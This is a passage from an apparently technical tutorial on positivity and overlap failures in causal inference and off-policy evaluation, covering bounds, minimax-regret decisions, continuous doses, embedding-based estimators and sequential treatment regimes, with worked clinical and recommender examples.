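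The slope limit also depends on how the analyst measures distance. If groups A and B were two units apart, a limit of 3 would be enough to include the truth. Categories such as diagnoses have no natural distance. With many covariates, most people are far from everyone else, so the limit hardly narrows the range.

### Assuming a direction

Sometimes an analyst knows the direction of a difference but not its size. If patients in group B are frailer, it may be reasonable to assume that they would do no better under treatment than group A. Their mean is then at most 2, and the average effect in the empty clinic lies between −1.5 and 2. The opposite assumption, that group B would do at least as well, gives a range of 2 to 3.5, which excludes the true effect.

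A monotonicity assumption says that the mean outcome never decreases as an ordered covariate, such as a risk score, increases. The mean outcome in an unsupported context is then no lower than in any supported context below it and no higher than in any supported context above it.

Assuming both monotonicity and a slope limit of 6 gives bounds of −1 to 2 in the clinic. With more covariates, the simple formula can fail when the two assumptions are combined. Suppose context 1 has support and context 2 ranks above it, so the mean in context 2 must be at least $\hat\mu(x_1,a)$. Context 3 is not ranked relative to either but lies close to context 2. Its tightest lower limit may then come from context 2, even though context 2 has no support, and the analyst has to solve the full linear program.

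Monotonicity can also apply to the actions. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, considers drug trials that test only a few doses, and assumes that a higher dose never makes a drug less effective or reduces its side effects. For example, if 40% of patients have the disease at dose 0 and 10% at dose 2, then between 10% and 40% would have it at dose 1, even if no patient has received that dose. Side effects have similar bounds. The assumption can fail if the disease and the side effects influence each other.

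### Shifted exposures and hidden confounders

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* extends smoothness bounds to policies that shift each person's exposure, such as cutting everyone's pesticide exposure by 20%. The method estimates outcomes inside a region with adequate data. For each shifted exposure outside that region, it takes the nearest point inside and allows the outcome to differ from the outcome there by up to $L$ times the distance. Using every point in the region could give narrower bounds, but using only the nearest makes confidence intervals easier to construct.

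The researchers applied the method to 259 mothers in California, using measurements of their exposure to seven classes of pesticide and later diagnoses of high blood pressure. If all seven exposures fell by up to 20%, at least 97% of the new combinations would stay inside the region. If only neonicotinoid exposure fell, a quarter would be outside it after a 5% reduction and nearly half after 20%, because exposures to several of the pesticides are strongly correlated.

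Using a standard estimator that relies on full support, the researchers estimated a protective effect for every reduction in neonicotinoids. They then allowed the probability of high blood pressure to change by up to 15 percentage points per standard deviation of distance, close to the steepest slopes in the fitted model. The resulting intervals included zero for every reduction of 5% or more, so the apparent benefit of those reductions depended on extrapolation.

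In simulations, the standard estimator's 95% intervals contained the truth as little as 60% of the time, while the new intervals contained it at least 95% of the time in every main setting. Coverage still averaged 97% when the slope limit was set to half its true value, but fell to 93% at a quarter. Intervals with some slack can still contain the truth when the limit is somewhat too low, but the clinic example has no such slack.

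All of these bounds rely on exchangeability. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (Cui and Li, 2025) allows exchangeability and overlap to fail together. In its model, accounting for hidden confounders as well as the recorded covariates may change a person's odds of treatment by a factor of at most $\Lambda$, except in a share $\delta$ of each treatment group, where the odds may change by any amount. With $\Lambda=2$, someone whose recorded covariates imply a 50% chance of treatment has a true chance between 33% and 67%. For people in the exempt share, the true chance may be 0% or 100%.

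If outcomes have no known limits, even a small exempt share means the average treatment effect could be any number. Cui and Li therefore bound the overlap-weighted effect, which gives no weight to people who were certain to receive one treatment. Its target population is even harder to describe than that of ordinary overlap weights, because the weights depend on unrecorded confounders.

### Making a decision when the bounds include zero

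The clinic should treat group A, where the benefit is known to be 2. It is unclear what to do with group B, where the effect could be anywhere from −5 to 5.

A maximin rule chooses the action with the best worst case. Treating group B could lower outcomes by 5 and leaving it untreated changes nothing, so the rule leaves it untreated. It does the same whenever the lower bound on the treatment effect is below zero, even if the effect could be anywhere from −0.1 to 5. Worst-case imputation in policy learning follows the same logic.

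Minimax regret instead considers the loss compared with the best decision in hindsight. Suppose the clinic treats a randomly chosen share $q$ of group B, and the effect lies between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$. If the effect is $u$, the average loss per patient is $(1-q)u$. If the effect is $\ell$, it is $-q\ell$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

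$$q=\frac{u}{u-\ell}.$$

For a range of −5 to 5, the clinic treats half of group B, and the regret is at most 2.5 per patient in the group. Treating everyone or no one in group B could lead to a regret of 5 per patient.

| Assumption about group B | Range of effects | Share treated under minimax regret | Actual value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome range only | −5 to 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Slope limit of 6 | −4 to 5 | 56% | −0.11 |
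| Slope limit of 3 | −1 to 5 | 83% | −0.67 |
| No better than group A | −5 to 2 | 29% | 0.43 |

The maximin policy has a value of 1 in every row, which is better because treatment actually harms group B. In world 2, where treatment would help group B by 4, the maximin policy would still have a value of 1, while treating half the group would give 2. The third row shows how a false assumption in the bounds affects the decision.

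In practice the bounds are also estimated from noisy data. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that, under a mild condition, a planner who maximizes the worst-case outcome (maximin) can do no better than ignore the data and keep the status quo. Another common standard rejects a decision rule if some other rule does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. When the noise is normally distributed and the bounds can include zero, every rule passes, even one that adopts a policy only when the evidence looks bad. The same data could come from a world where the policy helps or one where it harms, so a rule that adopts it more often gains in one world and loses in the other.

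Minimax regret uses the data, but when the bounds are wide compared with the noise, many rules achieve the lowest maximum regret. In one example, a government considers a policy that another country has tried. The effects in the two countries may differ by up to 18.75, and the standard error is 3.9. If the estimated effect abroad is 20, one optimal rule applies the policy to everyone, while another applies it to about 92% of people. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that randomizes least often, which here is the first one.

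Some people object to randomizing treatment because they think similar patients should be treated alike. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of treatment beforehand, even though they end up with different treatments. He also notes that treating a random share of patients works as an experiment. If the clinic treated half of group B, it would soon learn from its records that treatment harms those patients, and could stop.

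## What changes with continuous doses and very large action sets?

The clinic example has only four combinations of group and action, so a missing one is easy to spot. If the action is a continuous dose, almost every exact value is missing from any data set. An online shop with a million products has a similar problem. In both cases, analysts have to decide which other actions are similar enough to stand in for the one they are evaluating.

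### Why every exact dose has probability zero

A blood concentration of exactly 2 mg/L, to infinitely many decimal places, has probability zero for every patient, and so does every other exact value. The condition $P(D=a\mid X=x)>0$ therefore fails at every dose, even in a trial that assigns doses at random. For continuous doses, positivity is instead a condition on the density $f(a\mid x)$, which is the probability of a dose in a narrow interval around $a$ divided by the width of the interval:

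$$f(a\mid x)>0\quad\text{for every dose } a \text{ of interest and almost every } x.$$

If the mean outcome also changes continuously with the dose, the data identify the dose-response curve $m(a)=E[Y(a)]$. But Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, point out that a finite sample leaves almost every dose without data, so every estimate relies on patients who received a different dose.

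The simplest way to use those patients is to count anyone whose dose was within a distance $h$ of the target:

$$\hat m(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,|D_i-a|\le h}\frac{Y_i}{2h\,f(D_i\mid X_i)}.$$

The denominator is roughly the probability of a dose within $h$ of the target, so this is the IPS estimator with a range of doses as the action. A wider range includes more patients but mixes in outcomes from less similar doses. For a smooth curve, the error under the best choice of $h$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/5}$. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual root-$n$ rate.

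### Shifting each person's own dose

A dose-response curve describes what would happen if everybody received the same dose. A modified treatment policy instead changes the dose each person would otherwise have received, like the 20% cut in pesticide exposure discussed earlier. If $d(a,x)$ is the new dose for someone with natural dose $a$ and covariates $x$, the support condition is roughly

$$f(a\mid x)>0\;\Rightarrow\; f(d(a,x)\mid x)>0.$$

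Evaluating a policy requires a weaker positivity condition than estimating the whole dose-response curve, because only the doses that the policy would produce need support. Suppose concentrations of a drug are spread evenly between 1 and 3 mg/L in one group of patients and between 3 and 5 in another. The two ranges meet only at 3, so the data do not identify the dose-response curve anywhere except possibly there. Raising everybody's concentration by 0.5 would move only a quarter of each group out of its range. A policy that leaves that quarter unchanged and raises the rest by 0.5 has full support.

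A modified treatment policy also avoids the need to choose a window. If the policy lowers every dose by $\delta$, the density of the new doses at $a$ is $f(a+\delta\mid x)$, so the importance weight is

$$\frac{f(a+\delta\mid x)}{f(a\mid x)}.$$

Every patient can contribute to the estimate, which converges at the root-$n$ rate under suitable conditions. But large shifts can leave very little information. If doses at each covariate value are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, positivity holds for any shift $\delta$, but the average squared weight is $\exp(\delta^2/\sigma^2)$. With 10,000 patients, the effective sample size is then about 3,700 for a shift of $\sigma$, 180 for $2\sigma$ and 1 for $3\sigma$.

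Ring and Schomaker compared several such policies in simulations with 350 people and a yes-or-no confounder. When there was a gap between the two groups' doses, estimates of the dose-response curve were far from the truth. A policy that shifted a dose only if the new dose stayed within the group's observed range did much better, and its confidence bounds still contained the truth. But when the shift was large, this policy changed nobody's dose. Good support can mean that a policy does very little, so it helps to report how many people's doses it would change.

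Leaving some people unshifted also changes which effect is being estimated. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* instead keeps the original policy and bounds its effect.

### Which drug concentrations can a child reach?

The CHAPAS-3 trial compared combinations of HIV drugs in children in Zambia and Uganda, 125 of whom took efavirenz. Children on the same dose can have very different concentrations of efavirenz in their blood, partly because of variants in a gene that affects how quickly the body breaks it down. The usual target range is 1 to 4 mg/L, measured 12 hours after a dose, but doctors are less sure that it is right for children.

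In *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, Bao and Schomaker (2025) used data on 83 of these children to estimate a curve showing how efavirenz concentrations from 0 to 6 mg/L affect viral failure, defined as more than 100 copies of the virus per millilitre. A child who breaks down efavirenz slowly may be unable to reach a very low concentration on any acceptable dose, while one who breaks it down quickly may rarely reach a high one.

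To decide which concentrations have support, an analyst could set a minimum density, but its meaning would depend on the units. A density of 0.4 per mg/L is the same as 0.0004 per µg/L, so a cutoff of 0.001 would accept the concentration in one unit and reject it in the other. Bao and Schomaker instead use highest-density regions. For each set of covariates $x$, the region $\mathcal A_\alpha(x)$ contains the most likely doses, with a total probability of $\alpha$, such as 95%. The non-overlap ratio of a dose is the share of people for whom it is outside this region:

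$$\tau_\alpha(a)=P\big(a\notin\mathcal A_\alpha(X)\big).$$

The feasible dose-response curve then gives each person the target dose if it is inside their region, and otherwise the nearest dose that is.

In an invented example, half of the children break the drug down quickly and have concentrations normally distributed around 2 mg/L. The other half break it down slowly and have concentrations around 3.5 mg/L. The standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups, so the 95% regions run from 1.02 to 2.98 and from 2.52 to 4.48. The risk of viral failure is 60% at a concentration of zero and falls by 10 percentage points for each additional mg/L.

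| Target (mg/L) | Non-overlap ratio | Concentration assigned, fast group | Concentration assigned, slow group | Risk if everyone had the target | Feasible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 | 2.52 | 55% | 42.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.52 | 45% | 39.9% |
| 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.98 | 4 | 20% | 25.1% |

The two curves agree where everyone has support. Between targets of 0.5 and 1.5, the true risk falls by 10 points but the feasible curve falls by only 2.4. Below 1.02 the feasible curve is flat, because lowering the target no longer changes anyone's concentration. Bao and Schomaker therefore advise reading the horizontal axis as the concentration doctors aim for. Anyone who reads it as the concentration children actually have would underestimate the danger of low concentrations.

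In the CHAPAS-3 data, the non-overlap ratio was close to zero between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L for $\alpha$ of 90%, 95% and 99%. It rose outside that range, most sharply near zero. The feasible and standard curves were similar in the middle of the concentration range and diverged towards the ends. Bao and Schomaker also estimated a trimmed curve, which at each concentration covers only the children for whom that concentration has support, but this curve became unstable where the non-overlap ratio was high.

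In simulations, the feasible curve usually had a smaller error than the standard curve where support was poor. But Bao and Schomaker compared each estimated curve with its own true curve, so this is partly because the feasible curve is easier to estimate. They also acknowledge that the data determine the regions, and therefore what is being estimated, which makes confidence intervals harder to calculate.

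### Counting similar patients

The non-overlap ratio describes the population, so its true value is the same for a study of 80 children as for one of 80,000. Ring and Schomaker's diagnostic instead counts how many similar patients a particular data set contains. For each person, it takes their covariates and the dose the policy would give them, and adds up the observed patients, giving less weight to those who are further away:

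$$\text{effective data points}_i=\sum_{j=1}^n k\big((D_j,X_j)-(d(D_i,X_i),X_i)\big).$$

The function $k$ equals 1 for a patient who matches exactly and falls towards 0 with distance. By default, a patient counts as half a data point if one covariate differs by one standard deviation, or if the dose differs by half a standard deviation. A patient who differs by both amounts counts as a quarter. These distances reflect how far the analyst is willing to extrapolate, and changing them can change the result.

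Ring and Schomaker applied the diagnostic to 58 children from CHAPAS-3, with a target concentration of 1 mg/L at both 6 and 36 weeks. All but four children had at least four effective data points. The other four had fewer than 1.4 each, and three of them were the only children in the sample who had not taken their medicine as instructed. Their shortage came from this rare covariate value, so changing the target concentration would hardly help.

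When Ring and Schomaker also required patients to have the same type of metabolism, many more children had almost no support, especially those who broke the drug down slowly. Under the trial's dosing rules, these children's concentrations could not fall to 1 mg/L after 12 hours. Support is therefore weakest for some children at the lower limit of the usual target range, where doctors most need to know whether the drug still works. Analysts could exclude these children, leave their concentrations unchanged, or set their concentrations to 4 mg/L and everyone else's to 1 mg/L.

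Like Crump trimming, the diagnostic has the advantage of not using outcomes. But it counts 20 nearly identical patients on one side of the target the same as 20 patients spread around it, even though the second group provides more information about how the outcome changes. With many covariates, there may also be no patients similar enough to count.

### Thousands of products

Each action in a large action set has its own probability, but the log may contain few or no records of it. If a logging policy chooses uniformly among 5,000 products, a log of 10,000 records contains an average of two per product. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) reports that the mean squared error of IPS grew more than 300-fold when the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000 and the sample size stayed fixed.

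They propose weighting by the features of an action, such as a film's genre or a product's price, instead of by the action itself. (Machine-learning researchers call a list of such features an embedding.) Let $p(e\mid x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ has features $e$ in context $x$. Under a policy $\pi$, features $e$ then appear with probability

$$p(e\mid x,\pi)=\sum_a p(e\mid x,a)\,\pi(a\mid x),$$

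and the estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{MIPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p(e_i\mid x_i,\pi)}{p(e_i\mid x_i,\pi_0)}\,r_i.$$

Saito and Joachims illustrate marginalized inverse propensity scoring (MIPS) with three actions and one context. Each action can appear with any of three features, as a product might if a pricing algorithm varied its price.

| Action | Logging policy | Target policy | Ordinary weight | Probability of feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
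|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | undefined | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The log contains no records of action 1, but it contains every feature that action 1 can have:

| Feature | Probability under logging policy | Probability under target policy | Feature weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
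| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

Suppose the three features have mean rewards of 1, 0 and 2, whichever action they belong to. The target policy's value is then $0.45\times1+0.25\times0+0.30\times2=1.05$. Feature weighting gives this value on average. Ordinary IPS omits action 1 and gives 0.8.

The estimator is unbiased under two assumptions. The first, common embedding support, requires that any features possible under the target policy are also possible under the logging policy. The second, no direct effect, requires that the action affects the reward only through its features, so two actions with the same features in the same context have the same mean reward.

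### When the features leave something out

If the action also has a direct effect, the estimator is generally biased. Let $\pi(a\mid x,e)$ be the probability that action $a$ was the one chosen, given context $x$ and features $e$, when policy $\pi$ makes the choices. With $\mu(x,a,e)$ as the mean reward,

$$\text{bias}=E_x\Big[\sum_e p(e\mid x,\pi)\sum_a\big\{\pi_0(a\mid x,e)-\pi(a\mid x,e)\big\}\,\mu(x,a,e)\Big].$$

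The inner sum compares the logged actions with given features to the actions the target policy would choose with the same features. Saito and Joachims write the bias in terms of pairs of actions and their ordinary importance weights. The two versions are equivalent when those weights exist, but the version above also covers unsupported actions.

Suppose customers dislike something about action 1 that the features don't record, which lowers its reward by 3. The target policy chooses action 1 in 20% of cases, so the policy's true value falls by 0.6, from 1.05 to 0.45. The log doesn't change, so the estimate stays at 1.05. This is the two-worlds problem again, and assuming no direct effect rules out the second world.

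More detailed action features make a direct effect of the action less likely, but they also make shared support harder to achieve. If the features identify every action, the estimator reduces to ordinary IPS. Adding covariates involves the same tradeoff, since it makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy.

Saito and Joachims found that leaving out relevant features can reduce an estimator's error. In a simulation with 20 relevant features, error was smallest when the estimator ignored four of them, because the variance fell by more than the squared bias rose. In another simulation, they removed support from up to 900 of 1,000 actions. With the correct feature weights, the estimator's accuracy hardly changed, though estimating the weights from the log introduced some bias. But the simulated rewards depended only on the recorded features, so this test could not show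 the harm when actions also affect rewards in other ways.

Another test used 100,000 records from an online fashion shop with 240 items. With automatic feature selection, the estimator was more accurate than IPS in about 80% of runs. Without it, the two performed similarly. The shop chose items uniformly at random when it logged these data, so every item had support, and the test provides little evidence about items that a shop never shows.

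### Learning which actions are similar

When no useful features are available, analysts can try to learn them. In *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) train a model to predict rewards and use its internal representation of each action as the features. In a simulation with 1,000 records, increasing the number of actions from 50 to 1,000 raised the mean squared error of the model's own predictions from 0.64 to 62.3, while the error with the learned features stayed at about 0.55. With 1,000 actions, IPS had an error of about 0.7.

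Cief and colleagues show why this resembles smoothing over nearby doses. With one context and normally distributed features, the method estimates an action's reward by a weighted average of all logged rewards, in which the weight of record $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert e_i-f(a)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Here $f(a)$ is the learned position of action $a$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The model learns these positions from rewards, so if actions are identified only by name, it cannot assign a position to an action that never appears in the log. To do that, it must use features the new action shares with logged actions, such as category or brand.

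Another approach is to assume that the rewards of different actions depend on a few shared hidden factors. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) proves that, even without full support, a method of this kind can learn a policy whose average shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This is compatible with the two-worlds argument because the average is over worlds drawn from an assumed probability distribution. The policy can still be poor in a particular world where a missing action doesn't fit the shared pattern.

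### Rankings that never vary

Many websites always show a given user the same ranking, because randomizing it can reduce sales. If the new policy would show a different ranking, the logs contain no data on it for ordinary IPS to reweight. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi et al., 2026) instead uses the randomness in users' clicks. Its estimator weights the reward from each clicked item by the item's click probability under the new policy divided by its click probability under the old one.

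In one of the paper's examples, the old policy always shows items 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and the new policy does so only 10% of the time. The last column below adds invented average profits per click.

| Item | Click probability, old policy | Click probability, new policy | Weight | Profit per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 30 |

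The old policy earns a profit of 24 per user, and the new one would earn 27.7. Click weighting correctly estimates the new policy's profit at 27.7, whereas IPS counts only a tenth of the old policy's profit and gives an estimate of 2.4.

Tanaka and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased under two conditions. Any item that users might click under the new policy must have some chance of a click under the old one, and the expected reward after a click must depend only on the user and the item, not on the rest of the ranking. The second condition fails if, for example, a cheaper product further up the page makes people less willing to buy an expensive one they have clicked on.

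The estimator also needs click probabilities for rankings that a user has never seen. A model has to estimate these from other users who saw the item in a different position. Tanaka and colleagues show that errors in the model cause bias unless they leave the ratio of the two probabilities unchanged.

In most of their simulations, the ranking contained all six available items, so every item had some chance of a click. They then used data from a video app, with rankings that held only six of ten videos. The new estimator was still more accurate than the alternatives, but it was noticeably biased because some videos chosen by the new policy never appeared under the old one. Random clicks can replace random positions only for items that were on the page.

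### Advertisements that lost the auction

Online advertising has a similar problem. For each available slot, an auction shows the advertisement with the highest score, which often combines the advertiser's bid with a predicted click rate. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) explains why IPS can't detect an improvement in this setting. The weight is 1 when the old and new systems choose the same advertisement and 0 otherwise. IPS therefore counts only the old system's clicks on advertisements the new system would also have chosen, so its estimate for the new system can never exceed the old system's click rate.

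Yeom and colleagues treat the highest competing score as random. They divide the possible scores into ranges and estimate how often the highest competing score falls into each. Their approximate propensity for an advertisement is the probability that the highest competing score is in the same range as the advertisement's score, given that the competing score is not in a lower range. They calculate this probability for the old and new scores, use the ratio as the weight, and cap the largest weights.

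This quantity is not the probability that the system shows the advertisement, so the usual proof that IPS is unbiased does not apply. The method also assumes that similar scores mean similar competition, whoever the user is. If competitors bid more for people who are likely to click, the competing scores help predict the outcome. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out features such as the type of advertisement and the user's characteristics.

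In a test against a two-week online experiment at Naver, a South Korean internet company, the method correctly predicted whether the new system would have a higher or lower click rate 92.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a simpler model of competing scores. For daily results over two weeks, these percentages correspond to 13 and 11 correct days out of 14. The average size of the error was almost the same for both methods.

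In a separate simulation, both methods correctly predicted whether each of six new systems would have a higher or lower click rate than the old one. All six had higher rates, so a rule that always predicted an improvement would have done equally well. The new method estimated the size of the improvement more accurately, with an error of 4.9 percentage points compared with 25.6.

Naver has since used the method to decide which systems to test online, and skipped the test for one with a low estimate. Skipping a test saves money, but then nobody will find out if the estimate was wrong.

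### What makes an action similar enough

Analysts can also use data on the same action from elsewhere. Natsubori and colleagues do this within groups of hospitals that have similar average rewards. Suppose a hospital has never used a drug, but similar patients at another hospital had an average outcome of 5. An outcome model predicts 3 for the other hospital and 2 for this one. The method adds the error of 2 at the other hospital to the prediction for this one, which gives an estimate of 4. The estimate is correct if outcomes are 1 lower at this hospital, even though both predictions were too low.

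A larger group provides more data but makes it harder to predict every difference correctly. If the group contains only the target hospital, the method becomes the ordinary doubly robust estimator, and there is no data on the new drug. Natsubori and colleagues don't expect the model to predict every difference correctly in practice, but they use that condition to explain when the bias will be small.

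In each of these methods, information about an untaken action comes from other records that the analyst assumes are similar:

| Method | Where the information comes from | Main assumption about similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over doses | Patients with nearby doses | Outcomes change gradually with the dose |
| Feature weighting | Actions with the same features | The features capture the action's whole effect |
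| Click weighting | The same item in another position | The reward after a click does not depend on the ranking |
| Auction weighting | Advertisements with similar scores | Similar scores mean similar competition |
| Transfer between hospitals | The same action elsewhere | The model predicts the differences between hospitals |

The feasible dose-response curve is not in the table because it avoids most of this borrowing by giving some people a different dose.

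Analysts can partly test these assumptions by hiding all records of an action that has support, estimating its reward from the remaining data, and comparing the estimate with the hidden records. If the method fails this test, analysts have little reason to trust it for a missing action. Passing is weaker evidence, because actions may be missing for a reason that also makes them different. A shop might never show a product because of complaints about its quality, and a method that compares products only by price and category would then overestimate its sales.

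## Why does overlap shrink over a sequence of decisions?

Many treatments involve a series of decisions. A doctor may review a prescription every month, and an intensive care team may adjust a patient's fluids every few hours. Epidemiologists call a plan for the whole series a treatment regime, equivalent to a target policy. Without further assumptions, researchers can learn what a regime would achieve only from people who followed it throughout, and this group gets smaller with every decision.

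Suppose a data set contains 10,000 records of ten decisions each. If each recorded action matches the regime with probability 0.5, about $10{,}000\times0.5^{10}\approx10$ records match it throughout. If the probability is 0.9, about 3,490 records match over ten decisions and about 1,220 would match over 20. This also happens in a perfect experiment. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, calculates that a trial randomizing a treatment ten times would need nearly 12,000 patients to keep the chance of missing any of the 1,024 possible sequences below 1%.

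### Positivity at every decision

Let $X_t$ be the covariates recorded just before decision $t$, $D_t$ the action taken, and $H_t$ the history up to that point, including earlier actions. A regime $g$ gives an action $g_t(h)$ for each history $h$. Sequential positivity requires

$$P(D_t=g_t(h)\mid H_t=h)>0$$

at every decision $t$ and for every history $h$ that can arise under the regime. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near-Positivity Violations on IPTW-Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, states a stricter version for comparing many regimes. At each visit, both treatment and no treatment must be possible for every history that occurs among people still at risk.

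Consistency must also hold for the whole sequence, and exchangeability at each decision, given the history. The longitudinal g-formula then gives the mean outcome under the regime:

$$E[Y(g)]=\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_T}E[Y\mid x_1,\dots,x_T,\,g\text{ followed}]\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,g\text{ followed so far}).$$

The product describes how the covariates develop among people who have followed the regime so far. Weighting gives the same answer, with one factor for each decision:

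$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(D_t\mid H_t)}{\pi_0(D_t\mid H_t)}.$$

In a second invented clinic, patients start out alike and make two visits. Doctors treat half of them at the first visit. By the second visit, 20% of the treated patients have a side effect. Doctors continue treatment for 75% of those without the side effect and 10% of those with it. Patients treated at both visits have an outcome of +3 without the side effect and −7 with it.

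The mean outcome if everyone were treated at both visits is $0.8(3)+0.2(-7)=1$. The patients who received both treatments average about 2.68, because doctors usually stopped treating those who had the side effect. *Overlap-Weighted Orthogonal Meta-Learner for Treatment Effect Estimation Over Time* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) warns against estimates like this, which adjust only for what was known at the start. Weighting corrects the bias by giving patients treated twice a weight of $1/(0.5\times0.75)\approx2.67$ without the side effect and $1/(0.5\times0.1)=20$ with it.

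If no doctor ever continued treatment after a side effect, positivity would fail at the second visit, even though every patient had a 50% chance of treatment at the first. McClean and Díaz (2025) point out in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* that weighting on the starting covariates can't fix such a violation, and that selecting patients by later covariates can introduce bias. Dropping the patients with side effects would give a mean of +3, but no doctor at the first visit knows who those patients will be. The comparison group would also still include untreated patients who would have had the side effect if treated.

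### Regimes that respond to the patient

"Treat at both visits" is a static regime, since it prescribes the same actions for everyone. A dynamic regime lets the action depend on the patient's history, as in "treat at the first visit, then continue unless there is a side effect".

Suppose that patients who stop because of the side effect have an outcome of −1. The dynamic regime then has a mean of $0.8(3)+0.2(-1)=2.2$. We can identify this value from the data even if doctors always stop treatment after the side effect, because the regime prescribes stopping. If the side effect is a contraindication (a reason not to give the drug), the dynamic regime is also closer to what a doctor would consider. But evaluating it answers a different question, because its value doesn't depend on what continued treatment would do to patients with the side effect.

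The variable that makes treatment impossible often must be adjusted for as well. Jensen, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and responses to positivity violations in longitudinal studies*, examined the control of oxygen levels in patients on ventilators and proposed recording an "inability to intervene". They show that this variable will often be a confounder that changes over time. The side effect in the example is such a confounder because it affects both the second treatment and the outcome.

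*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) checks support for a discharge rule by testing whether clinicians discharged at least one patient in every state where the rule prescribes discharge, and kept at least one in every state where it prescribes staying. This test can detect a prescribed action that clinicians never took in a given state, but it can't show whether enough patients followed the rule throughout, so the study also examines the weights.

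### Stabilized weights

A marginal structural model describes how the mean potential outcome depends on the regime. For example, it might assume that only the number of treatments matters:

$$E[Y(a_1,\dots,a_T)]=\beta_0+\beta_1\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t.$$

The analyst can then estimate $\beta_1$ by pooling people on different regimes, and no longer needs many people on each regime. But the analyst must assume that three early treatments have the same effect as three late ones.

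Analysts usually fit these models with stabilized weights. For an uncensored outcome, the weight is

$$sw=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(D_t\mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1})}{P(D_t\mid H_t)}.$$

The numerator of a stabilized weight is the probability of the action given only earlier treatment, which keeps most weights closer to 1. In the two-visit clinic, 62% of the patients treated at the first visit are also treated at the second, so the weights of 2.67 and 20 become 0.83 and 6.2. The larger weight is still 7.5 times the smaller, because everyone on the same regime has the same numerator. Stabilizing helps when a model combines regimes, but it doesn't make any one regime better supported, and a probability of zero in the denominator is still a problem.

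Spreafico simulated survival studies in which patients in poor health were almost always treated. Even small violations of positivity increased the bias and variance of the weighted estimates, and capping the weights aggressively made the problem worse. A marginal structural model can also produce an estimate when the violation is structural, as in the studies with late entrants discussed earlier, but Gasparollo and Stensrud show that this relies on extrapolating beyond the data.

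### Changing the odds of treatment

Kennedy's incremental interventions multiply each person's odds of treatment by a chosen number $\delta$. If the propensity given the history is $e$, the new probability of treatment is

$$q=\frac{\delta e}{\delta e+1-e}.$$

With $\delta=1.5$, a propensity of 50% becomes 60%, and one of 5% becomes 7.3%. Propensities of 0 and 1 stay the same, so the intervention never requires an action that could not have happened. This is why Kennedy needs consistency and exchangeability but no positivity assumption. For a single decision, the mean outcome is

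$$E\left[\frac{\delta e(X)\,\mu(X,1)+(1-e(X))\,\mu(X,0)}{\delta e(X)+1-e(X)}\right].$$

Where $e(X)=0$, the unknown mean $\mu(X,1)$ has weight zero. The table shows the formula applied to the original clinic, which treats half of group A and either 2% or none of group B.

| Odds multiplied by | Mean outcome, thin clinic | Mean outcome, empty clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (current practice) | 0.46 | 0.50 |
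| 2 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 50 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| Limit as $\delta$ grows | −1 | 1 |

A moderate increase in treatment helps in both clinics because most of the additional patients are in group A. In the thin clinic, a very large increase reaches group B and does harm. In the empty clinic, increasing treatment to the limit still treats only group A, because no one in group B could have received treatment. The curve for the empty clinic is correct, but it doesn't show that treating group B would do harm.

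Kennedy acknowledges that these effects are more useful for describing gradual changes in practice than for recommending a treatment to a particular patient. In *Incremental causal effects* (2021), Bonvini, McClean and colleagues consider them especially useful when treatment happens at several times, because positivity is then more likely to fail. A single curve can also summarize the results however many decisions there are.

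Precision can still fall exponentially with the number of decisions. If every propensity is 0.5 and there are 10,000 records of ten decisions each, multiplying the odds of treatment by 1.5 at each decision leaves an effective sample size of about 6,800. Multiplying them by 5 leaves about 250, and always treating leaves about 10.

### Weights that adapt to violations

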